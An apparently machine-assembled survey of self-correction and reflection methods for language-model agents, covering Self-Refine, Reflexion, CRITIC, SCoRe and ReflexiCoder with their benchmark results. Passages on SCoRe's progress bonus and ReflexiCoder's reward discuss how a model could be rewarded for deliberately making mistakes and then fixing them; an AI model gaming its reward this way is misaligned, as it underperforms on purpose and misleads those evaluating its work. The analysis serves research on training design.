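# Self-correction and reflection in language model agents for robotics, code and science

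## How an agent reviews and revises its own work

Self-correction is any procedure in which a language model, or a system built around one, changes its own earlier output or action to fix an error. Researchers first developed such procedures for conversation and question answering, where a model drafts an answer, criticises the draft and rewrites it. Systems that repair software, direct robots and carry out research now use the same procedures.

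An agent is a language model that works towards a goal by taking actions and reading their results. The model cannot do this alone, because it maps one prompt to one answer and keeps nothing between calls. A second call can use the first answer only if other software copies it into the second prompt. This software, called the harness, supplies the model's context and tools, runs checks and decides when the work stops. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness", where LLM stands for large language model. Much of what looks like a model reconsidering its work is harness code that puts an old answer into a new prompt with a new instruction, and the textbook leaves open whether the model or the harness does the reflecting.

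Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, write the agent's cycle as a control loop. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $O_t$, which covers only part of the true state of its surroundings, and updates its memory:

$$M_t = \mu(M_{t-1}, O_t, Z_{t-1}, E_{t-1})$$

Here $Z_{t-1}$ is the model's reasoning from the previous step and $E_{t-1}$ is the feedback on its last action. The model uses the new memory to write its reasoning $Z_t$ and pick an action. If an error does not show up in $O$ or $E$, the model can detect it only by finding it in its own text.

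### The parts of the loop

Correction has six steps. The agent first proposes something, such as an answer, a patch or a grasp. It detects an error when a signal shows that the proposal is wrong. The model then diagnoses what went wrong and works out what to change, a step called reflection when the model writes this down. Next, it revises the proposal. A verifier checks whether the new result passes, and the harness then accepts it, starts another round or stops because the budget has run out. Finally, the agent may store a lesson for later attempts.

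The verifier can be a test suite, a proof checker, a sensor rule, another model or a person. The same check is often used both to detect errors and to accept results. A false alarm sends good work back for needless changes, while a false acceptance, where the verifier passes a wrong result, ends the loop with the error uncorrected.

In *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2023) compare correcting a model's output to medicine. The model is the patient, a critic is the doctor and a reviser is the treatment. The critic takes the task $x$ and the output $\hat{y}$ and returns feedback $c$, and the reviser uses all three to produce a new output. The feedback may be a number, which software can rank easily, or text, which can identify the faulty line.

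The source of $c$ matters a good deal. Intrinsic self-correction uses only the task and the model's earlier answer. External feedback is evidence from outside the model, such as a test result, a sensor reading, a measurement or a person's comment. Three methods from 2023 set the pattern for most later work, and they differ mainly in where $c$ comes from.

### Self-Refine: one model in every role

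Madaan and colleagues introduced Self-Refine in 2023 for tasks whose output is a single piece of text, such as dialogue replies, mathematics, code, or sentences that must contain given words. One prompt asks the model for a draft, a second shows it the draft and asks for criticism, and a third supplies both and asks for a rewrite. The harness repeats the criticism and rewriting until it reaches a fixed number of rounds or the model finds nothing more to fix. The method requires no additional training, and the model's own critique is the only feedback it uses.

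Madaan and colleagues reported gains of 5 to 40 percentage points over direct generation with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and gains of up to 13 points in code generation with Codex, an OpenAI model for programming.

Those gains overstate how much self-correction helps. In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a critical survey of the field, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that some prompts for first drafts had instructions or worked examples that did not fit the task, while the prompts for correction had appropriate ones. In those cases, part of the improvement comes from the better prompt. They also point out that a sentence that must include five prescribed words is unusually easy to check, since the model only has to look for the words.

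*A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) lists self-correction among the ways to improve an answer by using more computation while the model is in use. On that view, a fair test compares it with other uses of the same number of model calls, such as sampling ten answers and choosing the most common one. Kamoi and colleagues found that many self-correction papers never ran a comparison that strong.

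### Reflexion: a written lesson for the next attempt

Self-Refine revises a single text, but an agent searching a house makes dozens of moves, and a failure may show only at the end. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) designed *Reflexion* for such tasks. An actor takes the actions, an evaluator scores the whole attempt, and a self-reflection model reads the attempt and its score and writes a short account of what went wrong. The harness stores the account, restarts the task and adds the account to the actor's next prompt. It keeps between one and three accounts. The model's weights do not change.

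Reflexion's error signal was different in each set of experiments, and the results mean different things as a consequence.

In ALFWorld, a suite of text-based household tasks, a crude rule triggered reflection if the agent repeated an action and got the same response for more than three cycles, or if it took more than 30 actions. The agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over twelve trials. A comparison agent that had the same rule and restarts but wrote no lessons stopped improving after six or seven trials, which is good evidence that the lessons helped.

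In one example from Shinn and colleagues, an agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. In its first trial, it picked up the mug from desk 1, where the lamp also stood, then went to desk 2 and twice tried to switch on a lamp that was not there. In its reflection, the agent attributed the failure to the order of its search, saying it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. This diagnosis is doubtful, and in the second trial the agent took the mug first anyway. But it had also noted that the lamp was on desk 1, which was enough for it to finish the task in three actions. A reflection can therefore help even if it is wrong about the cause of a failure, at least when the next attempt takes place in the same environment.

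For HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the harness compared each answer with the true one and told the agent whether it had matched. In tests where the agent looked up its own articles, accuracy with GPT-4 on 100 questions rose from 39% to 51%. Kamoi and colleagues class this setting as unrealistic, which seems right, because an agent in real use has no answer key. With the key, the agent also revises only its wrong answers, so it can't replace a right answer with a wrong one.

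The best-known result comes from HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions. GPT-4 alone solved 80.1% of the problems, and Reflexion solved 91.0%. The model wrote its own tests, and the harness discarded any that were not valid Python and kept at most six. An interpreter then ran the function against these tests. If the function failed, the model reflected on the failure and rewrote the function. The benchmark's own tests were used only for the final score. The feedback behind the 91% therefore came partly from the model, which chose what to test, and partly from running the code, which determined whether the function passed.

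Reflexion's results depend heavily on the tests it uses. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, it scored 77.1%, below the 80.1% that GPT-4 scored alone. Shinn and colleagues attributed the difference to incorrect programs that passed the model's own tests. Among programs that passed all their self-written tests, 16.3% were wrong on MBPP, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. The tests also rejected correct programs. Of the programs that failed, 59% on MBPP and 40% on HumanEval were correct. Shinn and colleagues preferred this second kind of error because the model may notice during reflection that the test is wrong and keep the code, whereas accepting an incorrect program ends the run.

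They also took the loop apart on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust:

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 60% |
| Reflection without tests | 52% |
| Tests without reflection | 60% |
| Tests and reflection | 68% |

Without tests, the agent could not tell when a program was finished, and it kept editing programs that already worked. Tests alone caught errors, but the agent's fixes did not address them. Each eight-point step is only four problems, so the ordering is more reliable than the sizes of the differences. The method also depends on the underlying model. With starchat-beta, a much weaker model, HumanEval accuracy was 26% with or without Reflexion. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the team stopped after four trials because the agent showed no improvement.

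The design is still in use. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) applies it to agents that control household devices and whose memory holds at most three reflections. Its evaluator gives a score after every action, rather than only after a whole attempt has failed, as in the original.

### CRITIC: look it up, run it, then rewrite

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) has the model draft, criticise and rewrite, as in Self-Refine, but the model consults a tool before it criticises. The harness adds the tool's output to the critique, and the model rewrites using both. *CRITIC* uses one tool for each of three kinds of task.

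For factual questions, the tool was a Google search that returned up to 400 characters from the top page. The model could search up to seven times and revise its answer up to three times, and the process stopped early if two consecutive corrections left the answer unchanged. With ChatGPT, the average F1 score, which measures the overlap between an answer and the reference answer, rose by 7.7 points across three sets of questions. The gain fell to 2.3 points when the model had to supply its own evidence instead of searching. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, showed no gain without search.

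To reduce toxic language, CRITIC used Perspective API, a service that scores text for insults, profanity and similar content. The measure was the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a harmless prompt would score above 50% toxicity. ChatGPT's baseline was 19.2%. This fell to 4.0% when CRITIC used the API, but rose above the baseline to 22.3% when the model scored its own text instead. The comparison favors the tool, because Perspective API both guided the rewriting and graded the result.

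In mathematics, the Python interpreter accounted for little of the gain. The model wrote a short program for each word problem, and the interpreter returned error messages and the computed answer. On GSM8k, a set of school-level word problems, ChatGPT's score rose from 72.5% to 78.2% with the interpreter and to 77.0% without it. On TabMWP, where the problems come with tables, the score rose from 75.0% to 89.0% with the interpreter and to 87.0% without it. One plausible explanation for the gain without the interpreter is that the critique prompt includes its own worked examples, so the model gets more instruction on the second pass than on the first. On SVAMP, another set of word problems, text-davinci-003's score fell from 84.0% to 80.7% with the interpreter.

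Gou and colleagues also ran a version in which they corrected only the answers they knew to be wrong. On GSM8k with ChatGPT, it reached 83.9%, 5.7 points above the ordinary version. Much of the difference presumably comes from right answers that the ordinary version changed to wrong ones.

### Sorting the results by their feedback

Surveys classify Reflexion differently. Pan and colleagues cite it as an example of a model giving itself feedback. Kamoi and colleagues classify its experiments separately, placing those on games and programming under external tools and those on question answering under oracle information, meaning knowledge of the true answer. The second scheme is more useful because it sorts experiments by the evidence used for correction, which a method's name doesn't reliably show.

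Kamoi and colleagues reviewed work up to May 2024 and found no study that showed successful correction in general tasks when the feedback came only from prompting the same model. The exceptions were tasks where checking is much easier than answering, such as listing politicians born in New York, where the model can verify one name at a time. Correction also worked where reliable external feedback existed, and where developers had trained a model on large amounts of correction data. Kamoi and colleagues argue that feedback is the bottleneck, since models can usually fix an error when it is accurately described.

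A study that claims correction works must start from the best first answer that the available resources allow, a condition many experiments miss. If the revision uses a search engine, the first draft should use it too; otherwise the experiment may only show that search is useful. This matters less for a code interpreter, because there is nothing to run until a program exists.

Some models have since learned during training to do part of the review loop themselves. van Duijn and colleagues describe how DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, began to re-examine its own approach in the middle of an answer, without a harness prompting it, after reinforcement learning on problems with automatically checkable solutions. Checking those solutions also provided external feedback, but during training.

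### One small error in four settings

The following cases are invented, and each begins with an ordinary slip.

| Part of the loop | Conversation | Software | Robot | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | The model names Sydney as Australia's capital | The model writes a function that averages a list | The arm grips a cup and lifts | The agent weighs a product and computes a yield of 112% |
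| Detect | The user objects, or a search returns Canberra | A test with an empty list crashes | The gripper closes further than the cup's width allows | A rule flags any yield above 100% |
| Diagnose | It took the largest city for the capital | The function divides by zero | The grip was too high on a sloping side | The product still holds solvent, or the balance was off |
| Revise | It rewrites one sentence | It adds a line for empty lists | It finds the cup again and grips lower | It dries the product and weighs it again |
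| Accept or stop | A reliable source agrees | All tests pass | Camera and gripper both show a lifted cup | Two weighings agree and the yield is possible |
| Remember | Usually nothing | The new test joins the suite | Grip this cup lower | Dry this product for longer |

In conversation, an agent can easily retry an answer, but it may never get evidence that the answer was wrong. If it names the wrong capital and the user doesn't know the right one, the agent never starts to revise. Revision is easier when a function fails, because the error appears in a fraction of a second and identifies the line, and the harness can discard a bad repair and restore the earlier version as often as needed.

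When a robot drops a cup, it gets quick evidence that its grip failed, but that evidence soon goes out of date. The cup may have rolled under the table by the time the model has written two sentences about the grip. Speed is a known weakness here, and Arunkumar and colleagues note that one robotics model processes video too slowly for reactive control. If the cup broke, the robot can't try again with it.

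In the yield example, the main drawback is the wait. Drying may take a night, and if solvent turns out not to be the cause, the agent has to repeat the reaction with fresh material. The check is also weaker than the software test. It catches a yield of 112% because that is impossible, but it would miss a reading of 95% when the true yield was 80%.

Before Reflexion, agents in ALFWorld often went on for many moves as if they held an object they had never picked up. Reflexion's written lessons removed almost all of these failures, but they relied on a test harness that put every object back in its place before the next trial. In a real kitchen, a robot would have to start its second attempt with objects wherever the first attempt left them.

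## What a model gains from rereading its own answer

Intrinsic self-correction needs no test, tool or sensor, so if it worked reliably, an agent could catch many of its mistakes before a robot moved or a reaction started.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated several early successful experiments without the answer key. As in Self-Refine, they prompted the model separately for an answer, a review and a new answer. When the harness used the key to stop at a right answer, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. When the model had to judge its own answers, its accuracy fell to 38.1% after one round. On GSM8k, GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% over two rounds, and Llama 2, an open model from Meta, fell from 62.0% to 36.5%.

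The size of the loss depends on the wording of the review prompt. Wrong options in CommonSenseQA often look relevant, and Huang and colleagues think that a prompt to look for problems makes the model more likely to choose one. When a milder prompt only asked GPT-4 Turbo to verify its answer and explain, its accuracy on GSM8k fell by half a percentage point. But none of the three review prompts they tried on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 raised accuracy.

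Models did better when the same effort went into generating independent answers or writing a fuller first prompt. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated each problem scored 83.0% on GSM8k after nine responses, while a majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2%. On one of Self-Refine's tasks, writing sentences that contain given words, a fuller first prompt scored 81.8, and Self-Refine's correction prompts then lowered the score to 75.1.

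A bad revision can come from failing to find the error or from failing to fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues studied the two separately and, according to *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026), found that models can fix an error when told where it is but cannot find it themselves. This would mean that the whole difficulty lies in detection, but later experiments cast doubt on that.

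### People and models on the same task

People may also gain little from rereading an answer without new evidence, in which case the failure is not specific to language models. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving people and models the same tasks. Participants first answered from the task alone. They then saw the task again with an earlier answer, either their own or one from another person or model, and chose whether to keep or change it.

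The people were crowdworkers in India with at least a high-school education, usually with four or five per item. They and the models did three tasks. In the first, they picked which of four lines of reasoning led to a chosen answer, which could be wrong, for each of 709 mathematics questions. In the second, they read 908 film reviews and estimated each reviewer's rating from 1 to 10. In the third, they answered 250 questions about the order of events. The table gives the results before and after revision.

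| | Film ratings, mean squared error (lower is better) | Multiple-choice mathematics | Order of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.76 → 1.86 | 75.0% → 74.3% | 45.6% → 46.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.01 → 2.24 | 77.6% → 77.5% | 49.2% → 48.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.59 → 2.06 | 82.9% → 81.5% | 53.6% → 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.76 → 2.02 | 80.1% → 78.7% | 52.8% → 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.79 → 1.94 | 94.8% → 95.3% | 53.6% → 52.0% |
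| People, on average | 2.43 → 2.00 | 83.0% → 88.0% | 38.2% → 40.0% |

People improved on all three tasks and no model did. On film ratings, the average person started well behind the models and so had more room to improve, but that can't be the whole explanation. The three best annotators started level with Claude, at 1.60, and still got down to 1.21.

Tao and colleagues then ran the second pass ten times with the earlier answer in view and ten times without it. On the mathematics questions, four of the five models did equally well either way, and Claude did slightly worse with its answer in view. This makes apparent reflection hard to tell apart from answering again. Tao and colleagues write that no model gained significantly on any task, but in their own tests Claude did significantly better at ordering events with its earlier answer in view (54.8%) than without it (53.0%, p = 0.002).

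To compare the tasks on one scale, they express the effect of a revision in bits:

$$\Delta I = H(y^* \mid p^{(1)}) - H(y^* \mid p^{(2)})$$

Here $y^*$ is the right answer, and $p^{(1)}$ and $p^{(2)}$ are the model's distributions of answers before and after revision, each estimated from ten runs. $H$ is the cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives the right answer a high probability. With a single right answer, the formula reduces to $\log_2\big(p^{(2)}(y^*)/p^{(1)}(y^*)\big)$. A model that picks the right option in eight runs out of ten before revision and in four afterwards has lost one bit. For ratings, the equivalent is half the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the old squared error to the new one. Using the figures in the table, this is about −0.18 bits for Claude and +0.14 for the average person.

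Tao and colleagues call this quantity information gain, but they acknowledge that it adds no evidence beyond accuracy and squared error. It is not mutual information in the strict sense, which can never be negative. It also requires a fixed list of possible answers, so they could not apply it to the questions about the order of events. Information gain was at or just below zero for all five models on the mathematics questions, and clearly negative for all five on film ratings.

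Part of the loss on film ratings comes from the prompt, which told the model to agree or disagree with the earlier rating and not to copy the explanation. When Tao and colleagues asked for a change only where the model could name a specific error, the models revised much less, and the loss shrank but did not disappear. The rest may come from a pull towards each model's default rating. Models mostly improved people's ratings when revising them but mostly made each other's worse. Such a pull would produce both results, because it helps whenever the earlier rating is worse than the default.

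The same test on newer models gave a similar result. Over five runs on the mathematics questions, GPT-5-mini fell from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%. GPT-5-mini's drop is smaller than the spread between runs. Tao and colleagues tested these two models only on mathematics, so we don't know whether rereading would also make their film ratings worse.

### Knowing that an answer is wrong

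On the mathematics questions, the models in Tao's study showed some ability to detect their own errors, changing wrong answers between 3 and 21 times as often as right ones. Whether revising raises accuracy depends on the repair rate, which is the chance that a revision turns a wrong answer into a right one, and the regression rate, which is the chance that it turns a right answer into a wrong one. A model that starts with 80% of its answers right has four right answers it could spoil for every wrong one it could repair.

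In a further experiment, the harness signalled to each model whether its answer was right. With four options, a model that drops its wrong choice and guesses among the rest will be right a third of the time. DeepSeek-R1 repaired 41% of its wrong answers and Claude 37%. GPT-4o did no better than guessing, and Llama and Mistral did much worse, at about 17%. The signal helped mostly by protecting right answers; the models kept at least 97% of them. Knowing only that an answer is wrong seems to help much less than knowing where the error is, as Tyen's models did.

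Stronger models did better at this, which does not fit well with the error depth hypothesis. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper mistakes, such as misreading the problem, and that these are harder to correct than arithmetic slips. On 500 of the harder GSM8k problems, DeepSeek-Chat made 30 errors and repaired 5 (17%) when asked to check its work, while GPT-3.5 repaired 45 of 168 (27%) and Claude 3 Haiku 43 of 148 (29%).

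The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. DeepSeek made only 30 errors, so its true repair rate could be anywhere from 6% to 35%, a range that includes both of the other results. The models also classified their own errors as shallow or deep, and Claude 3 Haiku identified only 10% of its errors as errors. A few faulty entries in the answer key could produce the same pattern for a model that gets 94% right. Li retried only wrong answers, so the experiment gives no regression rate.

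Li also asked each model to locate its mistake and then gave it that location as a hint. With the hint, GPT-3.5 and Claude repaired about half as many errors as without it, while DeepSeek's repairs rose from five to eight. A model's guess at the location is evidently much less useful than the true location.

### The same mistake under another label

Tao's second-pass prompt presented every earlier answer as another annotator's work, even when the model had written it. This matters because models treat a statement differently depending on who appears to have made it.

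*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) places identical errors either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then has to continue. One test item gives 3 as the answer to 1 + 1. In Tsui's example, the model politely corrected the error when it came from the user, but ended its turn without comment when the same words were in its own reply.

Tsui measures the gap as

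$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after an error in the model's own reply}}{\text{accuracy after the same error from the user}}$$

A blind spot of 100% means that a model never recovers from errors in its own reply. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without extended reasoning and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. These models corrected the same errors for a user, so they had the knowledge to fix them.

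Training data is a likely explanation. In five common collections of example conversations, the typical answer contained no words that mark a change of mind, such as "wait" or "however". In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical answer contained between 30 and 170 such words. Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two collections, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error, with no training, shrank the blind spot by 89% on average. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot to begin with.

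These percentages are for planted errors, and they overstate what an agent would gain. When Tsui took mistakes that models had actually made and presented them as a user's mistakes, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Every item in the planted-error tests also contained an error, so a model that objected to everything would score well. For the same reason, the tests can't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

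Chen and colleagues applied the same idea to agents, whose harness labels each message as coming from the user, a tool or stored memory. They planted a wrong claim in the model's reasoning, such as 5 × 16 = 96, and kept only the tasks in which the model continued without correcting it. They then added an exact copy of the claim under one of these labels, followed by an instruction to audit the reasoning so far. A second model judged whether the first had explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

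The experiment covered nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in 12 combinations of model and subject with 30 tasks each. In ten combinations, at least one outside label significantly raised the rate of explicit correction, with gains of 23 to 93 percentage points. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, flagged 16.7% of the claims when it audited its own reasoning and 70.0% when the copy carried a memory label. A second copy inside its own reasoning raised the rate only to 23.3%, so the label mattered far more than the repetition.

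Final answers did not improve to match. Chen and colleagues rescored them for two models on arithmetic:

| Model and source of the claim | Called the claim wrong | Gave the right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, own reasoning | 16.7% | 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, memory label | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, own reasoning | 0.0% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, tool label | 3.3% | 86.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, memory label | 86.7% | 56.7% |

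None of the changes in final accuracy is statistically significant with 30 tasks. In the second row from the bottom, Llama almost never mentioned the error but was usually right anyway, because it had recalculated the figure without comment. This helps to explain why an outside label on every earlier answer did not improve accuracy in Tao's result.

Relabelling is therefore mainly a way to get errors reported. That has some value in a laboratory or a codebase, where an agent that silently recalculates a figure leaves the wrong one in the record for the next agent to use. However, the harness can apply the method only to a claim it has already flagged as suspect. Chen and colleagues also tested it only on wrong claims, so they do not know how often a model would reject a correct one. The label also offers little protection if the model is prompted to trust the labelled content. Qwen adopted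 a false claim from memory in 3.3% of tasks by default, and in 70% when the prompt included an extra sentence instructing it to treat the memory as true without checking.

### Failed attempts pull later ones towards them

A revision prompt normally includes the failed answer, which does some harm by being there. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 11 reasoning models solve problems from scratch and again with one or two wrong solutions in the prompt. They instructed the models to verify each of these solutions before writing a new one.

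GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, which were tested only on competition mathematics, lost at most 7.5 points. Most open models lost far more. With one wrong draft in view, gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 51.9% to 17.5% on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination and from 47.0% to 16.9% on a set of graduate-level science questions.

Cheng and colleagues selected problems that the best open models sometimes solved and sometimes failed, which left only ten from that examination. The losses would probably be smaller on an ordinary mix of problems. The drafts came from those same open models, so most of the tested models were reading another model's mistakes. But gpt-oss-20b also did badly with its own drafts. When it repeatedly revised its previous answer, its accuracy fell from round to round, while the accuracy of a majority vote over independent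 answers kept improving.

In the puzzle Game of 24, the models reused parts of a wrong draft's structure when they made new attempts. The player must combine four numbers to make 24. With 1, 4, 7 and 8, for instance, (8 − 4) × (7 − 1) is a solution. Each expression can be drawn as a tree of operations, and the fewer edits it takes to turn one tree into another, the more similar the expressions are. By this measure, attempts made with the wrong draft in the prompt were closer to that draft than attempts made from a clean start.

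When Cheng and colleagues warned models that the draft was wrong and should not be copied, accuracy still fell on nearly every benchmark. In cases where the model had itself judged the draft incorrect, Nvidia's Nemotron models recovered most or all of their accuracy, but gpt-oss-20b did not. For some models, then, detecting the error is not enough to restore accuracy while the draft remains in the context.

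Cleaning up the draft first works better. In one method, the model writes a fresh plan for the problem and keeps only the parts of the draft that fit the plan. This brought gpt-oss-20b back to 43.7% on the science questions, close to its clean-start score. Cheng and colleagues also trained the model to start over whenever it judged a draft wrong. This raised its score with a wrong draft from 17.5% to 40.6% on the 2024 examination problems, but it also made less use of correct drafts.

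This affects agents more than chatbots, because an agent's context fills up with failed commands and abandoned plans. The harness can discard them and restart from a clean prompt, but it then loses anything useful they contained. Reflexion's short written lessons are a compromise between keeping the full history and discarding it. They may carry less of the failed attempt's structure into the next one, although a lesson with a wrong diagnosis could presumably bias that attempt too.

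### Training a model to revise

Models may revise badly because their training contained few revisions. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning a model directly on revisions hardly helps. They collected pairs of wrong and right answers from Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and fine-tuned the model to produce the right answer after the wrong one. On 500 competition problems from a benchmark called MATH, its second answers then scored only 1.8 points higher than its first.

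Fine-tuning taught the model to correct the mistakes in its training data, but its own mistakes changed as it trained, and it got worse at correcting those. It also learned to leave most answers unchanged. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, also led the model to leave most answers unchanged. A model can earn the full reward by making its first answer as good as possible and then repeating it, so the reward doesn't favour learning to revise.

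Their method, SCoRe, trains in two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward only for its second answer:

$$r(y_2) - \lambda \, D_{\text{KL}}(\text{first answers} \,\|\, \text{first answers of the original model})$$

Here $r$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is a penalty that grows as the model's first answers drift away from those of the original model. The model can't improve its first answer, so it has to learn to improve the second. In the next stage it earns a reward for both answers and a bonus for progress:

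$$r(y_1) + r(y_2) + b\,\big(r(y_2) - r(y_1)\big)$$

A weaker version of the drift penalty applies here to both answers. The bonus is positive when a revision corrects an answer and negative when it makes a correct one wrong. Kumar and colleagues recommend a weight $b$ above 1. At test time the model gets no information about whether its first answer was right.

| Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong turned right | Right turned wrong |
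|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Self-Refine prompts | 52.8% | 51.8% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| Fine-tuning on answer pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The last two columns are shares of all problems. SCoRe changed the effect of revision from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, so the model mostly learned when to leave an answer alone. Regression fell from 30% of initially right answers to about 2%, while repair rose only from about 10% of initially wrong answers to 14.5%.

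A model that Kumar and colleagues trained only to give one good answer got 61.8% right on its first attempt. SCoRe's second answer beats that by 2.6 points, or 13 problems, but takes twice as many answers. The method looks better with a larger budget. With 32 answers per problem, a majority vote over independent attempts added 7.4 points, while a vote over 16 attempts, each revised once, added 10.5. The gain from revision was also larger in programming, where Gemini 1.0 Pro, trained on MBPP, went from 52.4% on its first answers to 64.6% on its second on HumanEval.

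The progress bonus could reward a model for making a mistake on purpose and then fixing it. Two right answers in a row earn a total of 2, while a wrong answer followed by a right one earns $1 + b$, which is more whenever $b$ exceeds 1. To discourage this, the design rewards a right first answer separately and uses the penalty to limit how far first answers can drift. The MATH results show no sign of deliberate mistakes, since 60.0% of first answers were right both with the bonus and without it. On HumanEval, first-answer accuracy was 1.3 points below the original model's, or about two problems.

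*ReflexiCoder* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trains Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, to write a draft program, reflections and corrected programs as one output. Training runs each program in the output against tests. An output gets no reward unless it follows the prescribed format. If it does, the reward depends on whether the final program passes every test, how much each revision improved the pass rate and how few reflections the model needed. After training, the model corrects its programs without tests and without running any code.

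| Share of problems solved | Qwen3-8B | ReflexiCoder, one answer | ReflexiCoder, with reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 89.0% | 94.5% | 95.7% |
| BigCodeBench | 32.6% | 35.0% | 36.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.8% | 52.2% | 54.1% |
| CodeForces | 23.7% | 37.3% | 37.7% |

Learning to revise mainly improved the model's first answer. Most of the gain appears in the middle column, where the model answers once without reflecting. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competition problems, training added 14.5 points and reflection added another 1.9. Rewarding the whole sequence still seems worthwhile, because ReflexiCoder beat a version with a plain pass-or-fail reward by an average of 5.2 points on three harder benchmarks.

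Jiang and colleagues argue that their reward is highest when the first draft is already right and needs only a brief tidy-up. Their published formula and weights imply the opposite. For a well-formed output with one reflection, the reward is

$$0.5\,(\text{final pass} + 0.5\,m) + (\text{final pass} + \text{rise in pass rate}) + 1$$

where $m$ is about 1 for a large improvement and 0.05 for a program that was already perfect. A draft that fails every test and a revision that passes them all earn 0.75 + 2 + 1 = 3.75. Two perfect programs earn about 0.51 + 1 + 1 = 2.51. The training compares several outputs for the same problem and reinforces the better-rewarded ones, so it would favour a failed draft with a successful repair over a draft that was right from the start.

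The mistakes could still be faked, since the good scores in the middle column are for answers the model produced without the prompt that triggers reflection. Checking this would require the accuracy of first drafts written with that prompt. The model also reasons less on HumanEval problems with the prompt, using an average of 1,743 tokens (word fragments) compared with 2,701 without it. This could be efficiency, as Jiang and colleagues believe, or the model could be less thorough with a draft that it will go on to revise.

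The model also does not decide when to reflect. It reflected exactly once on all 164 HumanEval problems and on 1,139 of the 1,140 BigCodeBench problems. In the smallest version, which has 0.6 billion parameters, the reward for improvement turned negative during training, which suggests that its revisions were making programs worse. Jiang and colleagues tested single-file programs, mostly in Python, and do not claim that the method extends to whole software projects.

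### Whether revision needs new evidence

Tao and colleagues conclude from their experiments that, without outside information, a model cannot become less uncertain about the right answer by rereading its own. Their own data count against this as a general rule, because the crowdworkers improved in the second pass without outside information.

A mathematics problem contains all the information needed to solve it, so someone who gets it wrong can improve on a second pass simply by doing more work. SCoRe shows that a model can also benefit in this way, at least modestly, once it has been trained not to change right answers to wrong ones. The evidence therefore shows that prompting alone rarely produced a gain in the models these studies tested, not that models cannot correct themselves.

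The newest of those models are GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and stronger ones were in use by late 2026. Reasoning models also check their work before answering, so a request to look again adds to checking they have already done. DeepSeek-R1 flagged every planted error in a small test by Chen and colleagues, yet in Tao's study a second pass added only half a point to its mathematics score. A model can get better at correcting itself while being prompted to do so helps less.

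More reasoning cannot supply a missing observation, however, which limits what this kind of training can do for robots and laboratories. SCoRe and ReflexiCoder were both trained on problems that a program could grade, and the prompts contained the information needed to solve them. A robot's prompt may not include the fact that the cup has slipped. Similarly, an agent that rereads its yield calculation can find an arithmetic error, but if the balance gave a wrong weight, rereading won't reveal it.

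## When to revise again and when to stop

A harness that receives test results or measurements still has to decide after each revision whether to prompt the model for another. That decision depends largely on how likely the current version is to be correct, since revising a correct version can break it.

Let $q$ be the probability that the current state is correct, and write $\alpha$ for the repair rate and $\beta$ for the regression rate. A revision adds correctness only where the state was wrong, which contributes $(1-q)\alpha$, and removes it only where the state was right, which costs $q\beta$. The expected change is therefore

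$$\Delta q = (1-q)\,\alpha - q\,\beta$$

and it is zero at the break-even point

$$q^* = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

Below $q^*$ another revision helps on average, and above it another revision does harm.

Suppose a model with $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$ revises 100 programs once. If 70 are correct at the start, it repairs on average 18 of the 30 wrong ones and breaks 7 of the 70 correct ones, a net gain of 11 points. If 95 are correct, only 5 programs are left to repair, so the same model repairs 3 and breaks 9.5 on average, a net loss of 6.5 points. Revision breaks even when the initial accuracy is $0.6/0.7$, or about 0.86.

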